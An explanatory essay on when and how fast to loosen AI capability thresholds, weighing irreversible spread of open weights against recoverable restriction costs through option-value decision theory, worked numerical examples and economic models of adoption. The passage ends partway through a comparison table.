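# Loosening AI capability thresholds: irreversible spread, recoverable costs and the value of waiting

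## What it means to loosen a capability threshold, and the two ways to be wrong

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, or a measurable proxy for it, above which extra safeguards or limits on release apply. A developer may release a model below the threshold much as it likes, but has to take further steps before releasing one above it, such as securing the model against theft, blocking certain requests or limiting who can use it. AI companies write these thresholds into their safety policies, and some legislatures now write them into law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

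A threshold that looked sensible when it was set may look wrong a few years later. Models improve, the cost of building them falls, and the people defending against misuse may or may not keep up. Sooner or later someone proposes to loosen the threshold, and the dispute is then about how fast to go. One argument for going slowly is that the two possible mistakes are unequal, because raising a threshold too early lets dangerous abilities spread for good, while one left too low can still be raised later.

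### Lines set by ability and lines set by computing power

The standard example of a capability threshold concerns weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

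OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must then add safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model, for instance one that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs safeguards during development too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High for both biological and cyber risk. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

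Legislators have preferred numerical thresholds based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes systemic risk from 10^25, a tenth of that, but lets a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones.

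Both kinds of threshold have a weakness. A developer can count training operations in advance, but the count is only loosely tied to danger, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less training. Distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, also passes on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A threshold set by ability is closer to what people are worried about, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

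### Open weights and hosted access

The risks a threshold guards against depend a good deal on how users get access to the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can watch for misuse, add filters later or cut off a customer. With open weights, the provider publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". People can copy the weights indefinitely, and a user can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further. The freedom to alter a model also makes open weights useful to researchers and to small firms that want to build on them.

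Loosening the rules for hosted models is therefore different from loosening the rules for publication.

### Four ways to loosen

Loosening a capability threshold means making any change that allows more capable models to proceed with fewer safeguards. The simplest way is to raise the threshold itself. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP of training compute, every model between the two would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

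A rule-maker can also loosen a threshold by narrowing its definition and keeping the number the same. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. Thresholds based on ability can be narrowed by changing their wording. "Helps a novice build a weapon" covers more models than "makes possible an attack that could not happen without this particular model". The second wording is close to the test Meta adopted in 2025 for its most serious category.

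A company can also weaken the safeguards behind a threshold without moving or rewording the threshold itself. It could keep its weapons threshold word for word but replace its classifiers with cheaper ones that let more harmful material through, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Moving the baseline is the least visible of the four. Many capability thresholds are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, but cautions that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is the set of tools a new model is compared with. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the tools available in 2021.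 For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed at a past date. The alternative is to compare each new model with whatever is on the market the day it comes out.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the choice. Let R_0 be the total risk at the frozen date, R_n the total risk once n further models are out, and m the largest increase the rule permits. With a fixed baseline the nth model passes only if

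R_n − R_0 ≤ m,

so the total never climbs above R_0 + m. With a baseline that moves at each release the test becomes

R_n − R_(n−1) ≤ m,

and after n releases the total may have reached R_0 + nm although nobody has broken the rule. Suppose the permitted increase is a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Twenty releases can then add two full points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of just this outcome, in which each model looks safe enough and the sum does not. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope when a developer justifies each open-weight release by its previous one.

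A moving baseline still has some merit. If a rival has already published an equally capable model with no safeguards, an attacker can use that instead, and restricting a second model may protect nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheaply available elsewhere, but also holds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow. Williams and colleagues are more doubtful, because a company may overrate its rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards. Accidents, such as bad health advice, also increase with the number of people using a model, regardless of what other models are available. And two models with different strengths may do together what neither can do alone. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 still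 allowed for comparison with competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, marked Google DeepMind down for this.

### Why anyone would want to

Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of virology. A model that knows less virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist fighting a disease.

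Fixed compute thresholds also catch more models over time. When the US government first used 10^26 operations as a threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Center for Data Innovation calls the resulting paperwork a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Falling costs also let more developers reach the threshold. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs keep falling, a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms and then private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think is impractical and undesirable.

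They suggest that a threshold defined relative to the best current models may stay workable for longer, and part of the EU's definition already refers to the most advanced models. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models small, but it also loosens automatically. Each time the frontier advances, last year's most dangerous model drops out of the category without anyone having decided that it has become safe.

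Competition is another reason to loosen a threshold. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This reason does not depend on whether the danger has fallen, so it is worth keeping separate from the argument that it has.

### How the same capability becomes less dangerous

Society can reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues call this societal adaptation. Their framework has five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and further damage follows. Thresholds act on the first two steps, while adaptation, which takes three forms, acts on the rest.

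A criminal might use a language model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their targets. A company can help society *avoid* this use by making its employees' names and contact details harder to collect, and courts can help by making punishment likely. The company can *defend* against the initial harm, so that emails fail even if they arrive, by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can *remedy* the effects of a successful break-in by, for example, planting false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that a thief can't tell which to trust. For a cyberattack on the power grid, similar measures include better detection of intruders, AI that finds and patches flaws before attackers find them, and backup generators in hospitals.

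If this is right, where a threshold should be set depends on what the model can do, who can get it, and how well everyone else can cope. A threshold set correctly in 2024 could be too strict in 2027.

But the framework describes how danger could fall without measuring how fast it does. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the specific measures they list. Their comparison with smoking is discouraging, since society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. They add that some harms may be permanent if left unchecked even for a while, and recommend staged release, which widens access gradually, to give defenders time. Adaptation is therefore a reason to keep a threshold in place for now and loosen it eventually.

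Defenses will also improve at different rates for different dangers. A software company can patch a vulnerability, but OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards available against a new pathogen of the worst class. A threshold based on capability can be loosened for cyberattacks and stay the same for pathogens. A compute threshold covers everything a model can do, so raising it loosens the limit for both.

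### Two ways to be wrong

Defences are adequate here if the benefits outweigh the harm still expected from a capability at the level of spread that loosening would bring. The level of spread matters because defences that cope with misuse of a hosted model may fail once anyone can download it. Adequacy is a matter of degree, but two columns, adequate and inadequate, are enough to separate the errors.

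| Decision | Defences are not yet adequate | Defences are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen | **Premature loosening.** The capability spreads before society can absorb it. | Correct. People gain the benefits and society can handle the misuse. |
| Hold | Correct. The threshold buys time while defences improve. | **Over-long restriction.** People go without benefits although the danger has become manageable. |

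The decision-maker chooses a row of the table but has to guess which column applies. The two errors also differ in how visible they are. Loosening too early may lead to an attack with a known date and known victims. Restricting for too long means that some treatments are never found and some firms never started, and no one can identify them. A regulator who fears blame will therefore lean towards holding, whichever error is worse.

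### The asymmetry argument

The case for loosening slowly does not rest on blame. It rests on five premises:

1. Spread cannot be undone. Once weights or methods are public, restoring the threshold does not bring them back.
2. The harm that results may be severe.
3. The costs of restriction are bounded, and society can recover them once the threshold loosens.
4. Waiting brings information about how dangerous the capability is and how good the defences are.
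5. The threshold really does delay spread.

These five premises, any of which could be false, imply that when nobody can tell which column of the table is true, it is better to keep the threshold and require stronger evidence for loosening it than for leaving it in place. The first three make wrongly loosening the threshold worse than wrongly keeping it. The fourth gives a reason to wait, which economists call option value: the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Without the fifth, the rule would have no effect on the world.

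It is hard to dispute that the spread of published weights is permanent. The claim is weaker for hosted access, because a provider can withdraw a release it regrets, though stolen or distilled copies may survive. Useful evidence on permanence comes from the record of what happened to models after publication and from experiments on whether safeguards withstand attempts to remove them. Controlled trials can assess severity by comparing what novices achieve with and without a model. If the model adds little to what a search engine provides, loosening the threshold too early is a small mistake, even if it is permanent.

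The most serious moral objection is to the claim that the costs of waiting are recoverable. Loosening a threshold later does not help a patient who died while it restricted a useful tool. A rule that seems absurd to the people it binds may also weaken the authority of sensible rules beside it, and that damage could outlast the rule. Measured costs of past restrictions are relevant to the first concern, and field studies of how people treat over-broad rules are relevant to the second.

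Waiting provides information only if somebody uses the time to test models and watch how people use them, and some facts about misuse appear only after release. A fair way to check whether waiting has helped is to look at whether past revisions to AI thresholds were driven by new findings or by something else, such as the competition Anthropic describes.

Whether a threshold delays spread at all depends on what substitutes are available and who has to follow the rule. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A restriction may then slow down a hospital that obeys it without affecting a criminal who downloads a different model. Evidence about delays comes from past limits on other technologies and from the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI put that gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task.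 That is roughly how long a single developer could have kept an ability out of general circulation by not publishing its model's weights. A rule that applied to every developer might have kept it out of circulation for longer.

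## Decision theory: what waiting is worth when one choice cannot be undone

In the 1970s, economists studying roads and other projects that permanently destroy wild land worked out how to weigh the losses from waiting against the risk of an irreversible mistake. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that approving a project whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected costs is too lenient if the project is irreversible and the planner may know more later. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she does not mind taking risks.

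### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to loosen a capability threshold now or hold it for one more year. There is a 20% chance that defences are inadequate. Loosening brings benefits worth 10 in the first year and a total of 90 in later years. If defences are inadequate, it also causes a permanent loss of 400. All amounts are present values in arbitrary units.

On average, loosening now is worth

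10 + 90 − 0.2 × 400 = 20.

This is more than zero, so the usual test approves it.

Now suppose that the regulator holds for a year, and that by the end of it she knows for certain whether defences are adequate. She gives up the first year's benefit of 10. Four times out of five the news is good, and she loosens and collects 90. Otherwise she keeps the threshold where it is, gaining nothing and losing nothing. Holding is therefore worth

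0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

Holding is clearly better, although loosening now also looked worthwhile, because a regulator who holds can still choose either way after she learns whether defences are adequate. If she has already loosened and then learns that they are inadequate, she can't avoid the loss of 400.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 20% figure. With the other numbers unchanged, holding is better whenever the chance of inadequate defences is above about 3%, but loosening would pass the usual test at any chance up to 25%. Between about 3% and 25%, a regulator who ignores the possibility of learning will loosen when she ought to wait.

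### Option value and its formula

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define option value as the difference between two valuations of the decision to hold, one by a planner who expects to learn and one by a planner who doesn't. Let θ be the unknown state of defences, and let L(θ) and H(θ) be the later value of loosening and of holding in that state. Then

OV = E[max{L(θ), H(θ)}] − max{E[L(θ)], E[H(θ)]},

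where E is the average over the possible states. In the first term the planner finds out the state and then picks the better option. In the second she has to pick whichever option is better on average. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because someone who knows the state can always do what she would have done without knowing it.

In the example, L is 90 if defences are adequate and 90 − 400 = −310 if they aren't, while H is 0 in both cases. The first term is 0.8 × 90 = 72. Loosening after a year without learning anything is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 310 = 10, which is the second term, so the option value is 72 − 10 = 62. Loosening now would be right only if the first year's benefits were worth more than 62, but they are worth 10.

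Fisher and Hanemann apply the same rule to a tract of mountain land in Mexico where a search had found a perennial wild relative of corn. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at about $0.8 billion. But the plant might prove very valuable, which gives preservation an option value of $0.33 billion. Development should therefore go ahead at once only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

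Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished this quantity from the ordinary value of information. The quantity is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to hold. The prospect of learning is worth less to someone who would otherwise loosen now, because she has to give up the 20 that loosening now is worth.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory today may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product goes up. Their option value is the best the firm can do if it is free to wait, minus the best it can do if it must choose now or never. For the regulator this is 72 − 20 = 52.

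Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts were equivalent. A correction followed in 2005, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the exact relationship. When holding is the better choice and loosening now has a positive expected value, as here,

Dixit–Pindyck value = OV + S − N.

N is the value of loosening now (20), and S is the value of being able to loosen a year later without having learned anything (10), so the net value of waiting is 62 + 10 − 20 = 52. Traeger calls the 62 the value of learning given postponement and the 52 the net value of postponement given learning. The second is more useful for deciding because a positive value is enough reason to wait, whereas the first must still be compared with the cost of waiting.

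An analyst can also make the mistake of counting option value twice. The 72 in the example already includes the benefit of learning, so adding 62 for "flexibility" would count that benefit again. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe option value as a correction for analyses that replace the uncertain future with its average. An analysis that allows for learning from the start doesn't need this correction.

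### Risk aversion and the precautionary principle

The regulator in the example is risk-neutral. She treats a 20% chance of losing 400 as equivalent to losing 80 for certain, and she still prefers to hold. A risk-averse regulator might refuse to loosen even if she could learn nothing by waiting, giving up an expected gain of 20 to avoid a 20% chance of ending up 300 worse off.

The two reasons for waiting can lead to different decisions once the learning stops. When nobody expects further tests to change anything, option value falls to zero, and a regulator who was waiting to learn more should decide, but a risk-averse regulator may go on waiting indefinitely. The shared name has caused some confusion. As Fisher explains, an earlier concept from 1971, also called option value, did depend on risk aversion and could be positive or negative.

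The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify how likely the damage has to be. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) call the principle devoid of practical content, though they think its basic message is clear. Unlike option value, which depends on the prospect of learning, the principle applies whether or not anyone will ever learn more. Option value is also an amount that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and Arrow and Fisher were explicit that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

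### Changing one assumption at a time

The example assumes that the regulator learns the truth within a year, that she can then act on it, and that nothing leaks in the meantime, though none of this is guaranteed.

Suppose first that nobody learns anything during the year. The odds are the same as before, and loosening is now worth 90 − 80 = 10. The regulator would have done better to loosen at the start and get 20. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as necessary for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

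The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can also help if the action itself becomes more beneficial over time. Defences may improve during the year even if nobody can measure them well. If the chance that they are inadequate falls from 20% to anything below 17.5%, holding is worth more than 20 even if nothing is learned. Such a small improvement is enough because the loss is so large compared with a year's benefits.

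Real tests are somewhere between perfect and useless. Say that a test wrongly fails adequate defences 10% of the time and catches a share s of inadequate ones, and that the regulator loosens only after a pass. Holding is then worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 310 = 2.8 + 62s,

which is more than 20 if s is above about 28%. That is a low bar. A test that misses most inadequate defences can still justify a year's wait, because each one it catches saves so much. But the bar goes up with the number of false alarms. If the test fails adequate defences half the time, it has to catch about 74% of inadequate ones.

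The regulator may also find that she can't loosen the threshold later. Agencies get used to their rules, and a temporary rule can stay in force after the reason for it has gone, as the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land did for decades. If there is a chance q that the threshold becomes permanent whatever the evidence shows, holding is worth (1 − q) × 72, which is still better than loosening now if q is below about 72%. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 400, loosening now would be worth 60, and a 17% chance of permanence would be enough to make it the better choice.

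Then there is the possibility that the capability spreads anyway within the year, through theft, imitation or another developer's release. Suppose that when this happens, the later benefits and the expected loss both follow, for a total of 90 − 80 = 10. With a chance r of such spread, holding is worth

(1 − r) × 72 + r × 10 = 72 − 62r,

which beats 20 while r is below about 84%. The figure is high because a failed attempt to hold costs the regulator little. She ends up with 10, when she could have had 20 by loosening at the start.

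This version favors restriction because it assumes that honest users get the benefits once the capability has spread. If the rule keeps binding honest users while criminals use a substitute, society bears the expected loss of 80 with no benefits to offset it. Holding is then worth 72 − 152r, and it is the better choice only if r is below about 34%. A regulator who is unsure whether a restriction will work should therefore be ready to drop it once the capability has spread.

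These break-even points also overstate the margin for error, because each one assumes that everything else is perfect. Suppose the test catches 60% of inadequate defences and wrongly fails 10% of adequate ones, the rule has a 40% chance of becoming permanent, and the capability has a 50% chance of spreading anyway, with the benefits following. Any one of these alone leaves holding worth at least 40. Together they reduce its value to 17, which makes loosening immediately the better choice. Someone who argues for waiting has to show that the whole plan will probably work, which is harder than defending each part separately.

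The calculation also assumes that release is irreversible, which fits open weights well, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Suppose the regulator allows hosted access now, learns after a year whether defences are adequate, and ends access if they are not. Let h be the harm done in that year if defences are inadequate. This plan is worth 10 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2h, or 82 − 0.2h. It beats holding if h is less than 50, an eighth of the loss from permanent release. Hosted access can therefore be worth allowing now even if, under the same estimates, it is better to wait before publishing the weights.

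### When irreversibility does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that the prospect of better information can only discourage an all-or-nothing decision that is completely irreversible. If a planner would wait when she expects to learn a little, she will also wait when she expects to learn a lot.

But many decisions about thresholds are matters of degree, and for these the result can fail. Epstein considers a person dividing her wealth between spending now and saving, who will learn more about the return on her savings before she next has to choose. She cannot get back money she spends, which is a reason to save more and keep her options open. The information should also help her invest better and leave her richer later, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on her coefficient of relative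 risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, a 1% gain in wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. The prospect of information makes her save more if her coefficient is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

Gollier and colleagues find the same dividing line for a problem closer to regulation. In their model people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much of it they have consumed in total. Expecting scientific progress gives them a reason to cut back less today, since they can adjust once they know how bad the damage is. It also means that they will take larger risks later, when the news seems good, and they may want to prepare for that by cutting back now. The second effect wins only if the consumers' prudence, a measure of how much more they save when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With v as the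 value they place on consumption, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

For people with constant relative risk aversion, this holds only when the coefficient is below 1.

A small increase in a compute threshold looks more like these problems than like clearing a forest. A government that expects much better monitoring next year could reasonably let a few more models through this year, because it will be able to respond to what it finds. Publishing the weights of one particular dangerous model is closer to Epstein's all-or-nothing case.

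Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists had treated sufficient conditions as if they were necessary, and that learning can still favour the flexible choice when those conditions fail. They examine two exceptions, which they judge somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. Their argument widens the range of decisions to which option value applies, but expecting to learn still does not always mean doing less now.

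A more practical difficulty is that some information comes only from taking the action. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann accepted that this strengthens the case for going ahead, at least on some scale. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site holds commercial quantities of oil. Fisher and Hanemann considered such cases untypical of environmental decisions, because biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat.

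AI seems to mix the two. Without releasing a model, researchers can test whether it helps novices, but they can't observe how criminals would adapt to it. If the regulator in the example could learn only from use, holding would be worth 10 and publishing the weights would be worth 20. But if she published, she would learn the results too late to act on them. A year of hosted access would teach her as much or nearly as much. It would be worth 82 − 0.2h, where h is the first year's harm, so it would be better than publication unless h exceeded 310.

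Policies have irreversible costs of their own. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a government deciding when to adopt a costly rule against pollution. The damage from pollution is permanent, which favours acting early. But the government also can't recover what it spends on the rule, which favours waiting until it is more confident that the rule is necessary. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe policy in this situation as guided by an environmental threshold and an economic one.

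*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) adds learning to this kind of model. Its planner doesn't know whether the social cost of pollution is on a rising or a falling trend, and updates her beliefs as she observes the cost. Larger random swings in the cost make her wait longer on average, as option value would suggest. A steeper possible trend, in either direction, makes her act sooner, so more uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. As time goes on, she demands more confidence before acting.

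Pindyck's argument about the sunk costs of policy applies differently to new and existing thresholds. Before a government adopts a threshold, the cost of setting up evaluations and safeguards is a reason to be sure they are necessary. Once the threshold is in force, companies have spent much of that money, and loosening won't return it. If they dismiss their evaluation teams and later need them back, they will have to pay again. These costs therefore give some support to not loosening an existing threshold.

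Restriction can also cause permanent losses outside the budget. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is therefore in a sense irreversible. Even in the best case, a regulator who holds for a year never recovers the first year's benefit of 10. Since both loosening and holding can cause permanent harm, the regulator has to compare the sizes of the harms and ask which decision leaves more choices open.

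The example can include permanent losses on both sides. Let K be the permanent cost of holding for a year, beyond the 10 already counted. Holding is then worth 72 − K, and is the better choice if K is below 52. That 52 is the Dixit–Pindyck value from earlier, which can be read as the largest permanent loss a regulator should be willing to accept by waiting. The argument for caution therefore holds even if the costs of restriction are permanent, as long as they are small enough. But K will probably grow with every further year of waiting, while less remains to be learned.

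### When nobody agrees on the size of the loss

The loss of 400 is the least certain number in the example. Estimates of the harm from an engineered pandemic could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and some people would refuse to put a number on it.

The exact size of the loss sometimes matters less than expected. If the regulator will learn the truth within a year, and the chance of inadequate defences is 20%, waiting has the higher expected value whenever the loss is above 140. An adviser who puts the loss at 150 and another who puts it at 50,000 should therefore both recommend waiting.

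Two other decision rules do not use probabilities. One is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Loosening now could leave the regulator 300 worse off, while the worst result of holding and learning is 0, so the minimax choice is to hold.

Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best the regulator could have achieved if she had known the truth from the start. If she loosens now and defences are inadequate, her regret is 300. If she holds for a year and defences prove adequate, her regret is only 10, the benefit she missed. If she holds forever and defences were adequate all along, her regret is 100. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to hold for a year and learn.

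Leaving the size of the loss open gives the following break-even points.

| Decision rule | If the truth will be known in a year | If there is nothing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 20% chance of inadequate defences | Hold for the year if the loss is above 140 | Hold for good if the loss is above 500 |
| Minimax regret | Hold for the year if the loss is above 110 | Hold for good if the loss is above 200 |
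| Minimax | Hold for the year if the loss is above 100 | Hold for good if the loss is above 100 |

If a regulator can learn more before deciding, the three rules nearly agree, so it hardly matters which one it uses. If it can't, and the loss is 300, it should loosen now under expected value but never loosen under the other two rules. People who disagree about how cautious to be in general may therefore still agree on a year of serious testing.

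The agreement is weaker if the test is imperfect. Suppose it catches 90% of inadequate defences and wrongly fails 10% of adequate ones. After a pass, there is still a 2.7% chance that defences are inadequate. Expected value then favours loosening if the loss is below about 3,300. Minimax rules it out for any loss above 90, because the worst case is still possible, and minimax regret rules it out for any loss above 180. Both minimax rules ignore how unlikely the worst case has become, so they cannot use evidence short of proof, which is a serious defect in a rule for deciding when to loosen a threshold. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also uses a worst-case criterion, but its worst case concerns what a developer knows and wants, and the regulator in its model still updates on evidence about the danger.

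Minimax also depends on which outcomes are listed. The worst result of holding is 0 only because the example leaves out disasters that the restricted model might have prevented. If a natural epidemic could arrive during the year, and the model would have helped scientists stop it, the worst case for holding may be as bad as the worst case for loosening, in which case minimax gives no reason to prefer either.

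Using expected value also causes a problem if the loss has no upper limit. Unless the test is perfect, a pass still leaves some chance that the defences are inadequate, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. The regulator would therefore never loosen, whatever the tests showed, and running them would be pointless. Anyone who recommends loosening slowly rather than never has to accept either that the loss is finite or that some probabilities are small enough to ignore.

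## Economic models of regulating and releasing a technology that cannot be recalled

The regulator in the two-period example waits a year and learns the truth whatever else happens. In practice, someone has to decide how quickly a technology should spread over many years while evidence arrives gradually, and the pace of spread may affect how much evidence there is. Economists have modelled this problem for AI since about 2023. Their models support conflicting advice on early release, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

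### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster reveals this at a random date, and every sector still using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become. Only some sectors are able to switch back to the old technology.

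In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, whether or not anyone uses it. They start with a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and assume that a danger would take 20 years on average to become apparent. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when this year's gain outweighs the risk of getting stuck. Let A be its yearly output with the old technology, B its output with the new one, and D the yearly damage after a disaster. Let p be the current chance that the technology is dangerous, a the yearly rate at which a real danger comes to light, and k the chance that the sector cannot then switch back. With r as the discount rate and g_O and g_N as the growth rates of the old and new technologies, the sector should switch if

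B − A > p × a × k × [A/(r − g_O) + (D − B)/(r − g_N)].

The bracketed term is the loss from being unable to switch back, which equals the old output the sector has given up plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. As p falls, the right-hand side shrinks and sectors switch one after another, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

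When the possible damage is larger than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. The damage grows with the technology, so the last term becomes very large as the new technology's growth rate, g_N, approaches the discount rate, r. Faster growth also makes the distant future so much richer that losing a few early years matters little. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year. The best time to take in spreading a new one to every sector is about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

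These figures are less dramatic than they look, partly because the two technologies start out equally productive. With growth of 2.6%, the new one is only about 11% ahead after 18 years, roughly when the first sector switches under the formula, so much of the delay is spent waiting for a technology that isn't much better yet. The illustration also assumes yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output, with half of all sectors stuck. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

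Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax delays adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, a regulator can improve on no regulation by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others unrestricted. Capability thresholds for particular dangers work in a similar way.

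### Learning by doing

All of this assumes that regulators learn about harms simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that many harms only show up in use, so a regulator learns nothing about them by waiting if nobody uses the technology. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in tests but change how people behave once millions of them use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his argument, adds the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

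Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the second period counts for 0.9 of the first, and there is a 45% chance of harm. Adopting everywhere loses 0.35 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35. But the planner then knows whether the technology is harmful, and if she can withdraw it, she continues only if it is harmless. That is worth 0.9 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.495 on average, which exceeds the first-period loss, so she should adopt everywhere at once.

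If adoption is permanent, the same planner should not adopt at all, but at lower chances of harm she should adopt in part. If the chance is 30%, a planner who can learn by doing should start with about 59% of the economy and hold back the rest until she has seen the result, whereas one who expected to learn nothing would adopt everywhere. If the chance is 35%, the planner who can learn should try the technology in about 46% of the economy, whereas the other would not adopt it at all.

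Gans compares learning by doing with learning by waiting, which he calls lab learning. The table shows how each changes first-period adoption relative to what a planner who cannot learn would choose. An optimist here is someone who would adopt without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists speed up |
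| By waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

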